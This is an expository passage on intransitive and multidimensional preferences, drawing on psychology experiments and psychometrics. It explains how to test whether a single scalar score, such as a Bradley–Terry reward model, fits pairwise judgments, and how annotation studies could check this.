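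The count is therefore a poor measure of distance from a ranking. Suppose a judge ranks ten items perfectly except for choosing the last over the first. This one reversal creates eight circular triads, because each of the eight items in between completes a cycle. Two reversals, third over first and sixth over fourth, create only two. Counting also ignores the strength of preferences. If we apply it to majority results, a cycle of 51% majorities counts the same as a cycle of 95% majorities, and the 55/40/5 example has a perfect coefficient of 1 even though the Bradley–Terry model fits it badly. (Whether one person's circular triad reflects an intransitive preference, a change of mind or a slip is a separate problem.)

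### Splitting the log-odds into scores and a cyclic remainder

The combinatorial Hodge decomposition gives a more informative summary by showing how much of the whole preference matrix the scores can explain. It splits the log-odds into a part that comes from scores and a remainder that runs in cycles. When every pair has an estimate, each response's score is the sum of its log-odds against all the others, divided by the total number of responses. Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds gives the remainder.

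For the 55/40/5 example, this gives scores of 0.13 for A, 0.91 for B and −1.05 for C.

| Pair | Log-odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | −0.78 | 0.98 |
| B over C | 2.94 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| C over A | −0.20 | −1.18 | 0.98 |

With three responses, the remainder is the same for each pair and equals a third of the cycle sum. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the original log-odds (5.86 + 2.89 = 8.75). The cyclic part therefore accounts for 33% of the total, although the majorities contain no cycle. For a pure cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 2/3, all three scores are zero and the cyclic part accounts for 100%.

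These scores differ from those of a Bradley–Terry fit because the decomposition averages log-odds, while the fit matches total wins. The two methods can produce different rankings. Suppose B beats A 55% of the time, A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. With equal sampling, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first because B's average win rate is 72.5% and A's is 72%. The decomposition puts A first because the gap between 90% and 99% is much larger in log-odds than in probability.

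Sampling noise is a bigger difficulty. A table for ten responses has 45 log-odds, but the scores can account for only nine independent directions of variation. If all ten responses were equally good, most of the noise would fall in the other 36, and the cyclic share would be around 80%. A large cyclic share in a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that the comparisons don't fit a single scale.

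The 2026 Bayesian model by Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa shrinks the cyclic part toward zero unless the data strongly support it. It also estimates the probability that each grade of transitivity holds. In a simulation of ten items with 20 comparisons per pair and a substantial cyclic component, the model's 95% intervals for the log-odds contained the true value about 92% of the time, compared with 36% for a Bayesian version of Bradley–Terry. The Bradley–Terry intervals were also shorter, which made the wrong model's estimates appear more precise.

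They then applied the model to 10,693 fights among ten canaries, recorded in 1936 and 1937. About 57% of the structure was hierarchical and 43% cyclic. Under the model, the probability that the birds could be ranked consistently was essentially zero. Males generally dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates, which could create cycles. For example, one female beat her mate, who beat another male, who beat her. Sex and mating together accounted for 82% of the hierarchical part but only 34% of the cyclic part.

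The canaries averaged about 240 fights per pair. A second dataset, on nine guanacos, had about 14 encounters per pair, and the model's estimated probability of a consistent ranking was 0.63, which leaves it largely uncertain whether one exists. For pairs that never met, the model can only extrapolate the log-odds.

### Similar options break the scale without a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model can fail even when everyone agrees on what they are judging. In a 1969 study by Amos Tversky and Edward Russo, prison inmates in Michigan looked at pairs of rectangles and picked the one with the larger area. He and Natenzon describe three of the rectangles, one slightly larger than the other two, which had equal areas. Participants picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when it had a different shape. They split 50–50 between the two rectangles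 of equal area.

The cycle sum is about 1.03, so no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits. Yet area is a single scale, and each pair has a right answer. The difference in area was the same in both comparisons, but it was easier to see when the shapes were similar.

These choices violate strong transitivity, which would require the 67% to be at least 85%. Tversky and Russo proved that strong transitivity is equivalent to simple scalability. A table of choice probabilities is simply scalable if each option can be given one score such that the chance of choosing it rises with its own score and falls with the other option's. No such scores can reproduce the rectangle data.

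The best-known preference data of this kind come from a 1971 experiment by Rumelhart and Greeno. They showed 234 undergraduates every pair of names from a list of nine celebrities and asked which person they would rather spend an hour talking to. (Carroll and De Soete give the time as 15 minutes.) The list had three politicians, three athletes and three film actresses, so some pairs were much more alike than others. When the choice was between the politicians Lyndon Johnson and Harold Wilson, 159 students chose Johnson.

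Rumelhart and Greeno compared Luce's model, which for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, with one by Frank Restle. In Restle's model, each option has a set of features with positive values, and any feature that two options share drops out of the comparison. Suppose one athlete has individual features worth 2, another has individual features worth 1, and both have a shared "athlete" feature worth 3. The first beats the second with probability 2/(2+1), or 67%. Against a politician with unrelated features worth 4, the "athlete" feature counts, so the second athlete wins with probability 4/(4+4), or 50%, and the first with probability 5/(5+4), or 56%. Bradley–Terry would give the second athlete and the politician equal scores because they tie, so it would require the first athlete to beat the politician 67% of the time too.

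*Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reports that the students' choices violated strong transitivity in 46% of the possible triples. Two studies of choices between gambles found violations in 25% and 26% of triples. These percentages are hard to interpret on their own because noise also produces violations. If three options were equally attractive, chance alone would make the observed proportions violate strong transitivity about three times out of four. The stronger evidence is that violations follow a pattern that can be predicted from how similar the options are, as with the rectangles.

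Carroll and De Soete also found that Thurstone's Case V, another model with one score per option, did not fit the celebrity data well. The best of the spatial models they tried was a two-dimensional "wandering ideal point" model. It places the celebrities on a map and assumes that, for each judgment, an ideal point is drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution and the student picks the celebrity closer to it. One axis of the map separated politicians from entertainers, and the other separated actresses from athletes. The second axis might equally have been gender, since all the athletes were men.

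The researchers recovered this map from choice proportions alone, without asking anyone which celebrities were alike. A scalar fit would have discarded the information about similarity. But the data combine the choices of 234 students, so the wandering ideal point may partly represent stable differences between students.

### Dividing the difference in value by a distance

Many models of similarity effects share one formula, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976:

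P(A preferred to B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B)).

Here u is an option's value, d is a distance measuring how different two options are, and F is an increasing curve with F(0) = 1/2. If d is the same for every pair, only the difference in value matters, as in Bradley–Terry. Otherwise, the same difference in value produces a more lopsided split when the options are more similar. If F is logistic, the rectangle data imply that d was about 2.4 times as large for the differently shaped pair as for the similar pair.

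Thurstone's full law of comparative judgment also has this form. Its distance between two specimens is the standard deviation of the difference between their perceived qualities, which is small when the two perceptions tend to fluctuate together. Case V removes this effect by giving every pair the same distance.

He and Natenzon prove that a preference matrix fits Halff's formula if and only if it satisfies moderate transitivity. The proof that the formula implies moderate transitivity is short. The difference in value between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. The distance between A and C is at most the sum of the other two distances, because d satisfies the triangle inequality. So if A beats B and B beats C, the ratio of value difference to distance for A and C is at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios. Without the triangle inequality,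 the formula can fit any matrix that satisfies weak transitivity.

Moderate transitivity is still a demanding condition. He and Natenzon count the possible orderings of the pairwise probabilities from most to least lopsided. With five options, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of the orderings that weak transitivity allows. People sometimes violate moderate transitivity. Rieskamp and colleagues report an experiment with three gambles of nearly equal expected value, in which participants preferred A to B 59% of the time and B to C 72% of the time, but A to C only 51% of the time. Rieskamp and colleagues present this as a failure of strong transitivity, but it also violates moderate transitivity, since 51% is less than 59%. These percentages were converted from ratings of preference strength, so they are weaker evidence than direct choices would be.

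Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that similar options are easier to compare because people can ignore the features on which they match. A phone plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is clearly better than one at $10.95 a month and $4.45 per gigabyte. Comparing the second plan with one at $32 a month and $1.60 per gigabyte is harder because the buyer has to weigh a much lower data price against a much higher monthly fee.

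Shubatt and Yang tested this idea in experiments where they set each option's value, so they could identify mistakes. When the ratio of value difference to dissimilarity was lowest, participants made errors and answered repeated questions inconsistently more than four times as often as when it was highest. Their measure explained about 70% of the predictable variation in these choices, and more than 90% in choices between lotteries and between delayed payments.

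A matrix can fail the Bradley–Terry test and still have a meaningful order, because any matrix that fits Halff's formula has a consistent ranking. But a Bradley–Terry fit may not recover that order. The 55/40/5 example fails the slightly stricter version of moderate transitivity in He and Natenzon, because A beats B and C by exactly the same margin. Raising A's win rate against C from 55% to 56% satisfies that condition. Halff's formula then ranks A first, while a Bradley–Terry fit with equal sampling still ranks B first.

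### Why reward-model data rarely allow these tests

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts the use of the Bradley-Terry model to rank language models in Arena with its use in reward modeling. At the time of writing, Arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 language models, or over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give only N/2 comparisons.

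When each response appears in only one comparison, the data contain no loops, and the model can match any label the judge gave by adjusting the gap between the two responses' scores. The likelihood-ratio test therefore has zero degrees of freedom, and collecting more isolated pairs would not change that.

Datasets with several responses per prompt often don't help test whether comparisons fit a single scale. If one labeler ranks five responses and the developer extracts ten pairs from the ranking, those pairs can't form a cycle, because a ranking puts all five in a single order. They also provide only one judgment per pair, which is little evidence about preference probabilities.

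Sun and colleagues explain that reward models can be fitted to such sparse data because they predict scores from features of the text, so one comparison informs the scores of many other responses. This makes misfit possible again, but it is harder to diagnose because a network may predict preferences poorly for several reasons. Its features may omit relevant information, it may need more training, judges may disagree, or no scalar score may fit. Accuracy on held-out comparisons can't distinguish these causes when the held-out pairs are isolated too.

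Arena's data are dense enough to test for a single scale, with an average of about 200 comparisons for each of the 8,385 possible pairs of models. But the items compared are language models, whose results are pooled over many prompts. A single scale could fit the pooled results well even if preferences on individual prompts form cycles.

### A small set of closed triples

A developer could collect data for this test without changing the main dataset. One reasonable design would take 50 prompts with three responses each and collect 30 judgments on each of the three possible pairs, for 4,500 judgments. Each judge would see only one pair per prompt, to keep the choices independent. The interface should record ties so that the developer can tell indifference from disagreement.

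Adding the likelihood-ratio statistics for the 50 triples gives a test with 50 degrees of freedom. If the responses are closely matched, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting cycle sums that are typically around 0.5, which corresponds to errors of roughly 4 percentage points in each fitted probability. If many pairs were lopsided, the test would be less sensitive, and simulating data from the fitted model would give a more reliable threshold than the chi-square approximation.

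Judges' preference for the response they see first can make comparisons appear not to fit a single scale. Suppose three responses are identical, judges pick the first one shown 60% of the time, and the interface always shows A before B, B before C and C before A. The log-odds around this cycle then add up to about 1.2, whereas on a single scale they would add up to 0. Showing each pair equally often in both orders removes this effect.

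It would be useful to choose half of the triples at random from the current policy's responses and construct the other half to include near-copies. The three translations in the earlier example, two of which differ only by a typing error, would make a suitable constructed triple. Their cycle sum is about 2.9, which 30 judgments per pair would usually be enough to detect in a single triple. If only the constructed triples fail, similarity is the likely cause, and the scores may still be adequate for comparing responses that differ as much as the randomly chosen ones.

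## Telling intransitive judgment from shifting preferences and noise

In the earlier preference cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, and a scalar reward model gives all three the same score when the pairs are sampled equally. These probabilities don't show why the choices form a cycle, and at least three processes could have produced them.

- Mixture of rankings: the judge ranks the responses A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest of the time. Two of these rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A.
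- Intransitive preference: the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but picks the wrong response by mistake one time in three.
- Random error: the judge always ranks the responses A, B, C, but errs a third of the time on A against B and on B against C, and two thirds of the time on A against C.

Skewed noise can produce an error rate above one half. Suppose A is worth 2 points more than C, and noise subtracts 2.5 points from A's advantage two thirds of the time and adds 5 points otherwise. The noise averages zero, but C wins two thirds of the comparisons. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use skewed noise to build the same cycle from one fixed ranking.

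Chance can also create a cycle. Someone who chooses at random makes a quarter of all triples circular. In the same way, a quarter of triples of equally good responses will show a majority cycle, no matter how many judgments the developer collects on each pair.

The information that equal scores lose depends on the process that produced the judgments. With random error, the judge has a ranking that the scores miss, so the remedy is more careful labeling. With a mixture of rankings, each ranking could have its own scores, but pooling the judgments removes the record of which ranking produced each one. With intransitive preference, no scores could represent the judge's preferences even at a single moment, though a pairwise preference model could. If the responses were equally good, equal scores are correct and lose nothing.

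### Tversky's gambles

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), the best-known attempt to find cycles in people's preferences, starts from a rule that seems sensible. An employer cares most about intelligence but distrusts small differences in test scores, so when two applicants are within 3 IQ points of each other, the employer picks the more experienced one. If three applicants have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and six, four and two years of experience, the employer picks the first over the second and the second over the third, but the third over the first because their scores differ by more than 3 points.

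Tversky designed five gambles to provoke intransitive choices. The payoffs fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Each card showed the payoff as a number but the probability only as a black sector of a disc, so neighboring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighboring gambles by payoff and between distant ones by probability.

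Tversky held a preliminary session with eighteen Harvard students and kept the eight whose choices already tended to be intransitive. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight saw every pair of gambles 20 times, with irrelevant gambles in between. Six of them violated weak transitivity, five significantly by Tversky's test. When interviewed afterward, one participant described the rule almost exactly but did not think it would lead to intransitive choices.

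Tversky's statistical test was wrong, however. Weak transitivity is a set of inequalities, and when the data violate them, the likelihood-ratio statistic does not follow the usual chi-square distribution. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) redid the calculation with the correct distribution, and only one of the violations remained significant. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) reports this result and counts more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

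### The limit on mixtures of rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues also argue that weak transitivity is the wrong thing to test. They describe a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and ranks three places to meet a student by distance, nearest first. Each day's ranking is transitive, but over a term the professor's choices between pairs of places form a cycle, with each place chosen over the next two thirds of the time. People's reasons for preferring one gamble to another could shift in the same way.

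A mixture of rankings can't produce just any cycle, though. A single ranking makes at least one, and at most two, of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" true. Averaging over any mixture gives the triangle inequality:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

For the cycle at 2/3, the probabilities sum to exactly 2, the most a mixture of rankings allows. Only an equal mixture of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B produces this cycle. For a cycle at 0.7, the sum is 2.1, so no mixture can produce it. When judges must choose one option from each pair and there are at most five options, a table of probabilities fits some mixture if and only if every triple satisfies the inequality. With six or more options, the table must also meet further conditions.

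This limit is much looser than the Bradley–Terry condition, and the two don't rank departures in the same order. In the earlier example of a translation with and without a typing error, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.50 and 0.48. They add up to 1.93, so readers with different rankings could produce them. Yet their log-odds have a cycle sum of 2.86, which is larger than the 2.54 for the cycle at 0.7. So a large cycle sum is not evidence against a mixture.

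Regenwetter and colleagues applied the limit to 107 data sets that pooled choices across people. Twelve violated it, four significantly at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. Six of Tversky's eight participants also violated it, but only one significantly. That person chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.25 one 60% of the time, the $4.25 one over the $4.00 one every time, and the $4.00 one over the $5.00 one 75% of the time, for a sum of 2.35. The researchers also ran a new experiment in which 18 unscreened students chose between gambles from three sets. One student violated the limit significantly, in two of the sets.

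The pooled data sets are weak evidence about individuals. If several hundred people each answer once and the totals satisfy the inequality, the people could all have consistent but different rankings, or many could have cycles that cancel out in the totals. The results for individuals who answered 20 times are more direct evidence. To check that their test could detect violations, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated data from 1,000 random tables of probabilities outside the limit and correctly rejected the mixture model for 76.6% of them. But an intransitive judge whose probabilities fall inside the limit would pass the test no matter how much data the researchers collected.

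### Repeated answers and error rates

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, gives an example of such a judge. In 100 passes through three pairs, the judge chooses A over B, B over C and C over A on 66 passes, and makes the opposite choices on the other 34. Every pass is a cycle, but the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are each 0.66. They sum to 1.98, so the data satisfy the inequality. Looking at the three answers from each pass together reveals the cycles.

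The inequality can also fail when the judge has a consistent ranking. Suppose someone who ranks the options A, B, C makes errors 10% of the time on A against B and on B against C, and 30% of the time on A against C. The sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above 2. Regenwetter and colleagues use the same probabilities for a second professor and conclude that only this professor's rationality is in doubt. That conclusion follows only if the professor never makes mistakes.

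Birnbaum's main objection is that the statistical test in the reanalysis treats every choice as an independent draw from the same mixture, even when one person makes all of them. Birnbaum compared each of the 18 students' 20 passes through the gambles and found that for 15 students, passes farther apart in time were less alike. If the draws were independent, 15 or more students would show this pattern about four times in a thousand. People's preferences seem to drift over time instead of varying at random from one question to the next.

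Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed during a short session and that errors occur independently in each answer. Asking the same question twice in a session therefore lets an analyst estimate the error rate. If the person errs with probability e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1−e), because they differ only when exactly one is wrong. Answers that change 18% of the time imply an error rate of 10%. With three pairs, each asked twice, the analyst can estimate both the error rates and how often the person holds each of the eight possible preference patterns, two of which are cycles. The analyst then tests transitivity by checking whether the model fits the data significantly worse when those two patterns have probability zero.

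The next table applies this to the cycle at 2/3. Every row gives the same preference matrix and the same three equal scores.

| Source of the choices | Answers that change within a session | Passes that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking changes between sessions, no errors | 0% | 0% |
| Cycle in one direction in 2/3 of sessions, reversed in the rest, no errors | 0% | 100% |
| New ranking drawn for every judgment, no errors | 44% | 33% |
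| Fixed cycle, errors on 1/3 of answers | 44% | 33% |
| Fixed ranking, skewed errors | 44% | 33% |

Repeats easily distinguish a stable ranking from a stable cycle when answers rarely change within a session. They can't separate the last three rows, because in all three every answer is independent and has the same probability. Birnbaum notes that a fixed cycle with errors and a mixture redrawn for every choice can make identical predictions. The true-and-error model favors the fixed cycle only because it assumes that preferences don't change within a session and that error rates are below one half. Its conclusion is therefore convincing for a judge who gives the same answer 90% of the time, but much less so for one who changes 40% of the answers.

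Birnbaum did agree that there was little evidence for the kind of cycle Tversky reported, and cited an earlier study of similar gambles in which an estimated 1% of participants were truly intransitive on one triple.

### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018) found stronger evidence in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, using different lotteries based on a mathematical paradox. Lottery X pays £15, £15 or £3, lottery Y always pays £10, and lottery Z pays £27, £5 or £5, with each outcome equally likely. If the lotteries are independent, X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. A person who always picks the likelier winner must therefore choose in a cycle, preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

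One hundred students went through 11 triples of this general kind twice, with other tasks in between. Excluding a control triple, 26.5% of their patterns were cycles. On the triple just described, 59% were, which is hard to explain without intransitive preference. A judge who draws a new ranking for every choice can produce cycles at most a third of the time. A judge with a fixed ranking and error rates below a half can produce them at most half the time, and can approach that rate only by choosing almost at random on one pair and almost never erring on the other two.

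Cycles became more common among answers that people repeated, whereas they should have become rarer if errors had caused them. On 366 occasions a participant gave the same three answers both times, and in 117 of these (32%) the answers formed a cycle.

However, the cycles mostly ran in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. Participants tended to choose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, so they can't usually have been picking the likelier winner. Butler and Pogrebna also asked participants to choose from all three lotteries at once. They chose Y 48.5% of the time, but chose it over Z in only 35.5% of direct comparisons. No mixture of rankings can produce both figures, because any ranking with Y on top also puts Y above Z. But people may weigh lotteries differently when they see three, so this result is weaker evidence of intransitive preference in pairwise choices than the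 repeated cycles are.

In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021), Birnbaum took four of these triples and collected enough answers to analyze each person separately. Participants saw each pair twice in each of 30 short sessions, or 60 times in all. Birnbaum removed two people who answered almost at random. The remaining 22 typically gave the same answer 90% of the time within a session. Seven of them showed significant evidence of intransitive preference at least part of the time, and one held the same cycle for an estimated 95% of the experiment. But for 20 of the 22, the most common pattern was transitive.

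One participant's answers varied for the first 21 sessions, but in the last eight they formed the same cycle on all four triples, both times. Over the whole experiment, the three choice probabilities for each triple added up to between 1.52 and 1.78, well within the range the triangle inequality allows, so an analyst with only the preference matrix would have had no reason to suspect a cycle.

### Using response times

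Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use a different method based on how long people take to choose. People tend to decide more slowly and make more errors when two options are nearly equal in value to them. Cycles that come from noise should therefore include at least one slow choice.

In a reanalysis of two lottery experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, people violated weak transitivity on average on 20.56% of the possible cycles in one data set and 15.42% in the other. The researchers called a choice fast if a participant's average time on that pair was below the participant's own median. In the first data set, 54% of the violations involved only fast choices, compared with 90% in the second.

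This comparison is only a rough guide, and the paper also gives a stricter criterion. It concludes that someone prefers A to B if, at every possible deadline, the person is at least as likely to have chosen A by then as to have chosen B. Write D for A's momentary advantage over B, which is the true advantage plus noise. The person chooses A when D is positive and B when it is negative, and decides faster the farther D is from zero. Choosing A before a given deadline then means that D is above some level m, and choosing B before it means that D is below −m. If A leads at every deadline, P(D > m) is at least P(D < −m) for every m. But the average of D equals

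the integral from m = 0 to infinity of [P(D > m) − P(D < −m)],

so it can't be negative. Since the noise averages zero, the average of D is the true advantage.

In the skewed-noise example, C beat A by half a point two thirds of the time, and A beat C by 7 points the rest of the time. A is chosen less often but much faster, so C isn't chosen more often than A at short deadlines, and C doesn't meet the criterion for being preferred. The criterion also handles mixtures of rankings, for a similar reason. If each ranking comes from scores, A's advantage over B, B's over C and C's over A add up to zero in each ranking. Their averages over the mixture also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

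The argument requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, but it does require a stable link between how strong a preference is and how quickly the judge chooses. A judge who sometimes checks facts and sometimes goes by style would break this link. Checking facts takes longer even when it leads to a strong preference, so a slow choice would no longer indicate a weak preference. A mixture of these two habits could then be mistaken for a cycle.

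The theorem also assumes that the choice probabilities and response-time distributions are known, but the experiments could only estimate them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues present one participant in the second data set as a clear case of intransitive preference, yet that participant made one of the three choices in the cycle in 12 of 20 repeats (60%). A fair coin flipped 20 times would land heads at least 12 times in about a quarter of such runs.

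The strict criterion confirmed about 19% of the violations in the first data set and 40% in the second. The others remain undecided, since failing the criterion doesn't show that a violation came from noise. Together with Birnbaum's repeated cycles, these results make it hard to argue that people are never intransitive, but they don't establish how often people are.

### A repeat test for annotators

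An annotation team could copy most of this on a small set of closed triples. Each judge would see every pair in a triple twice during a session, once in each left-right order, with comparisons from other prompts in between. The repeats have to be close enough that preferences don't drift, but far enough apart that the judge doesn't remember the earlier answer. Memory is a bigger problem with text than with lotteries. A judge who repeats a mistake from memory makes the error rate look too low and a cycle caused by that mistake look real.

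Regenwetter and colleagues recommend offering a tie option because forcing people to choose between equally good options adds random choices to the data, and these easily form cycles. The team could then analyze triples without ties as before and report the others separately.

Suppose 60 judges each work through five triples in this way, for 1,800 judgments, and a judge's two answers to the same question differ 18% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 10%. A judge with a fixed ranking would produce a cycle on 9% of single passes, but would repeat the same cycle on both passes about 0.7% of the time. Errors alone should produce about two repeated cycles among the 300 judge-triple combinations. A judge with a real cycle would repeat it 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). If the team found 15 repeated cycles, it could estimate that preferences were intransitive in roughly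 8% of the combinations.

Repeating the same triples a week or two later would show whether rankings shift. A judge who is consistent within each session but ranks the responses differently across sessions has changing preferences, not intransitive ones. If different judges hold different rankings, the cycle in the pooled data comes from their disagreement. If answers often change within a session, repeats won't identify the cause, and the team should make the task easier or the instructions clearer before looking for cycles.

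Response times are very easy to record, but reading takes up most of the time in a text comparison, so whether a pair counts as fast or slow would largely depend on the length of the responses. The strict criterion avoids this problem because it compares only choices on the same pair. Judges will still read faster the second time, so the team should record which pass each answer came from. Estimating the distributions of response times would also take far more than two repeats per judge.

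Checking whether judges agree with themselves is probably a better way to filter out careless ones than asking questions with an obvious answer. Five of Birnbaum's participants failed more than half of the questions in which one lottery was clearly better, and two of these participants failed every such question while agreeing with themselves 99% of the time. They consistently chose the lottery with the narrower range of prizes.

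### From lotteries to text

Tversky's theory gives some reason to expect cycles in judgments of text. Tversky proved that a judge who compares two options one quality at a time and adds up the advantages, with three or more qualities, is transitive over every possible set of options only if each advantage counts in proportion to its size. A judge who overlooks small differences in accuracy but cares a lot about large ones breaks this condition. Tversky expected people to compare quality by quality when a display presents the options that way, and to form an overall impression of each option when they see the options one at a time. A form that asks which response is more accurate, then which is clearer, may therefore encourage cycles.

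In another experiment, closer to this kind of judgment, Tversky had students choose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He selected 15 of 36 students in a preliminary session and fitted the applicants' scores to each student's apparent threshold for noticing a difference in ability. About 31% of triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% expected if the students satisfied weak transitivity. When shown the record, one student said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But the students saw the scores on a chart and did not have to work out the applicants' qualities from prose.

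People seem to be more consistent when researchers aren't trying to provoke cycles. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, participants made each choice among artworks, brands and gambles 15 times, and a probabilistic model of transitive choice fit most of them. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared written statements of motives and could mark two as equally important. About 60% of them had no violations, and the average rate was 4%, compared with 52% (14 of 27 cases) if they had picked among the three answers at random. However, short statements about one's own motives are much easier to compare than long answers to a technical question.

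The rates from lotteries are therefore a poor guide to how often intransitive preference affects a reward model. They can differ widely even between lottery experiments. On the triple with prizes of 15, 10 and 27, the true-and-error model's estimate for the most common cycle was 51% of Butler and Pogrebna's participants but only 2% of the patterns in Birnbaum's experiment. The prizes were the same apart from the currency, but Birnbaum used different students and a table in which one draw determined the outcome of both lotteries.

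## Reading one score fitted to several qualities or groups

A scalar score can mislead even when no judge's choices form a cycle. Responses differ in several qualities, and people disagree about which qualities matter most, but a reward model gives each response one number. Researchers in educational testing have long studied this problem, because exams often reduce several skills to a single mark.

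### What a single-trait model measures

Item response theory is a family of models that relate a person's answers on a test to a trait that nobody can observe directly. In the simplest one, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the pupil's ability minus the item's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry model with pupils competing against test items. A common extension gives each item a discrimination, a number that sets how steeply the log-odds rise with ability. If the items draw on two skills, the log-odds become

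a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the pupil's levels of the two skills, a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations for them, and d is higher for easier items.

Testers often fit a single-trait model to such data anyway. In 1986, Wang proposed that the fitted trait is then roughly a weighted sum of the skills, now known as the reference composite, with weights that come from the items' discriminations. Suppose a math test has 15 algebra items and 5 geometry items, all with the same discrimination, and the two skills correlate at 0.6. The reference composite is the weighted sum that the items together discriminate best, and here it gives algebra about four times the weight of geometry. (The weights are the leading eigenvector of MΣ, where Σ is the correlation matrix of the skills and M, for this test, has 15 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.) With ten items of each kind, the weights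 would be equal. The choice of items therefore determines how much algebra counts, though the test writers may never have discussed it.

Liao, Bolt and Kim (2024), in *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement*, cite simulations that support Wang's conjecture for many realistic tests. They also show that the blend can change from one end of the scale to the other. Their data come from a reading test taken by more than 75,000 American kindergarten and first-grade pupils. Its 20 items progress from naming letters to choosing letters, decoding, and filling in blanks. Two skills, correlated at 0.616, explained the answers. The letter-naming items depended only on the first skill, the decoding and fill-in items only on the second, and the eight items in between on both. An item's easiness correlated at 0.922 with how closely it followed the first skill,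 so the easy items mostly measured letter recognition and the hard ones decoding.

Liao and colleagues fitted a single-trait model and then estimated how strongly its scores depended on each skill. Among pupils with scores below zero, the weights were 0.44 for letter recognition and 0.72 for decoding. Above zero, they were 0.16 and 0.92. They describe letter recognition as outweighing decoding in the lower half, which is true of their simulations but not of these coefficients. In a simulation with two skills correlated at 0.7 and a large difference in difficulty, the weights were about 0.62 and 0.36 in the lower half and 0.35 and 0.62 in the upper half. When both sets of items were equally hard, the weights stayed near 0.49 throughout. A one-point gain can therefore reflect better letter recognition for one pupil and better decoding for another.

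### When a second quality does little harm

Few tests measure exactly one trait, so psychometricians have studied how much the other traits matter. In *Multidimensionality and Structural Coefficient Bias in Structural Equation Modeling*, Reise, Scheines and colleagues (2013) constructed tests in which every item depended on one general factor and one of several narrower factors. They fitted a single-trait model and used it to estimate how strongly the general factor predicted an outcome. The true coefficient was 0.50.

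With three narrower factors and a general factor that accounted for only 20% of the variance that items shared, the estimates were 0.33 to 0.35, about a third too low. They were about 0.45 when the general factor accounted for 50% of that variance, and 0.49 when it accounted for 85%. The number of narrower factors also mattered. With 18 items and a 20% general factor, three groups of six items gave an estimate of 0.34, while six groups of three gave 0.41. With six groups, more of the item pairs had only the general factor in common, so the narrower factors had less influence on the fitted trait.

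Measures of overall fit did not reliably indicate the size of this bias. In two of the nine-item tests, the general factor explained half of the shared variance and the estimate was 0.45. But the two tests scored 0.89 and 0.59 on a standard fit index, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual threshold. The same caution probably applies to tests of whether a single scale fits preference data.

A dominant general factor is fairly common in practice. In *Electronic Health Literacy in Swiss-German Parents*, which analyzed 703 people's answers to a questionnaire, the general factor explained 76% of the shared variance. Ignoring the rest of that variance changed the items' estimated relation to the trait by an average of 9%, which the study described as negligible.

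Treating 76% or 85% as a safe level for a reward model would be risky, because these studies use scores to describe people, whereas a developer uses reward scores to change a policy. Suppose politeness accounts for a tenth of the variation in scores among the reference policy's responses, and accuracy for the rest. If training can increase politeness much more easily than accuracy, most of the early gain in score may come from politeness.

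### The exchange rate between accuracy and politeness

Wang's idea can be applied to rewards by treating responses as pupils and comparisons as test items. In a simple example, each response is either accurate or inaccurate, and either polite or rude. Some annotators are told to judge only accuracy. They choose the accurate response over the inaccurate one with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time, and pick at random when the two responses are equally accurate. Other annotators judge only politeness in the same way. Every pairing of the four types of response is equally common, and the developer fits one score to the pooled labels.

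| Share of labels that judge accuracy | Points for accuracy | Points for politeness | Predicted chance that accurate but rude beats inaccurate but polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.46 | 1.33 | 30% |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 50% |
| 75% | 1.33 | 0.46 | 70% |

In the last row, accuracy is worth 2.9 times as much as politeness because the developer collected three accuracy labels for every politeness label. Nobody chose that ratio, and the developer might have collected more accuracy labels because they were cheaper.

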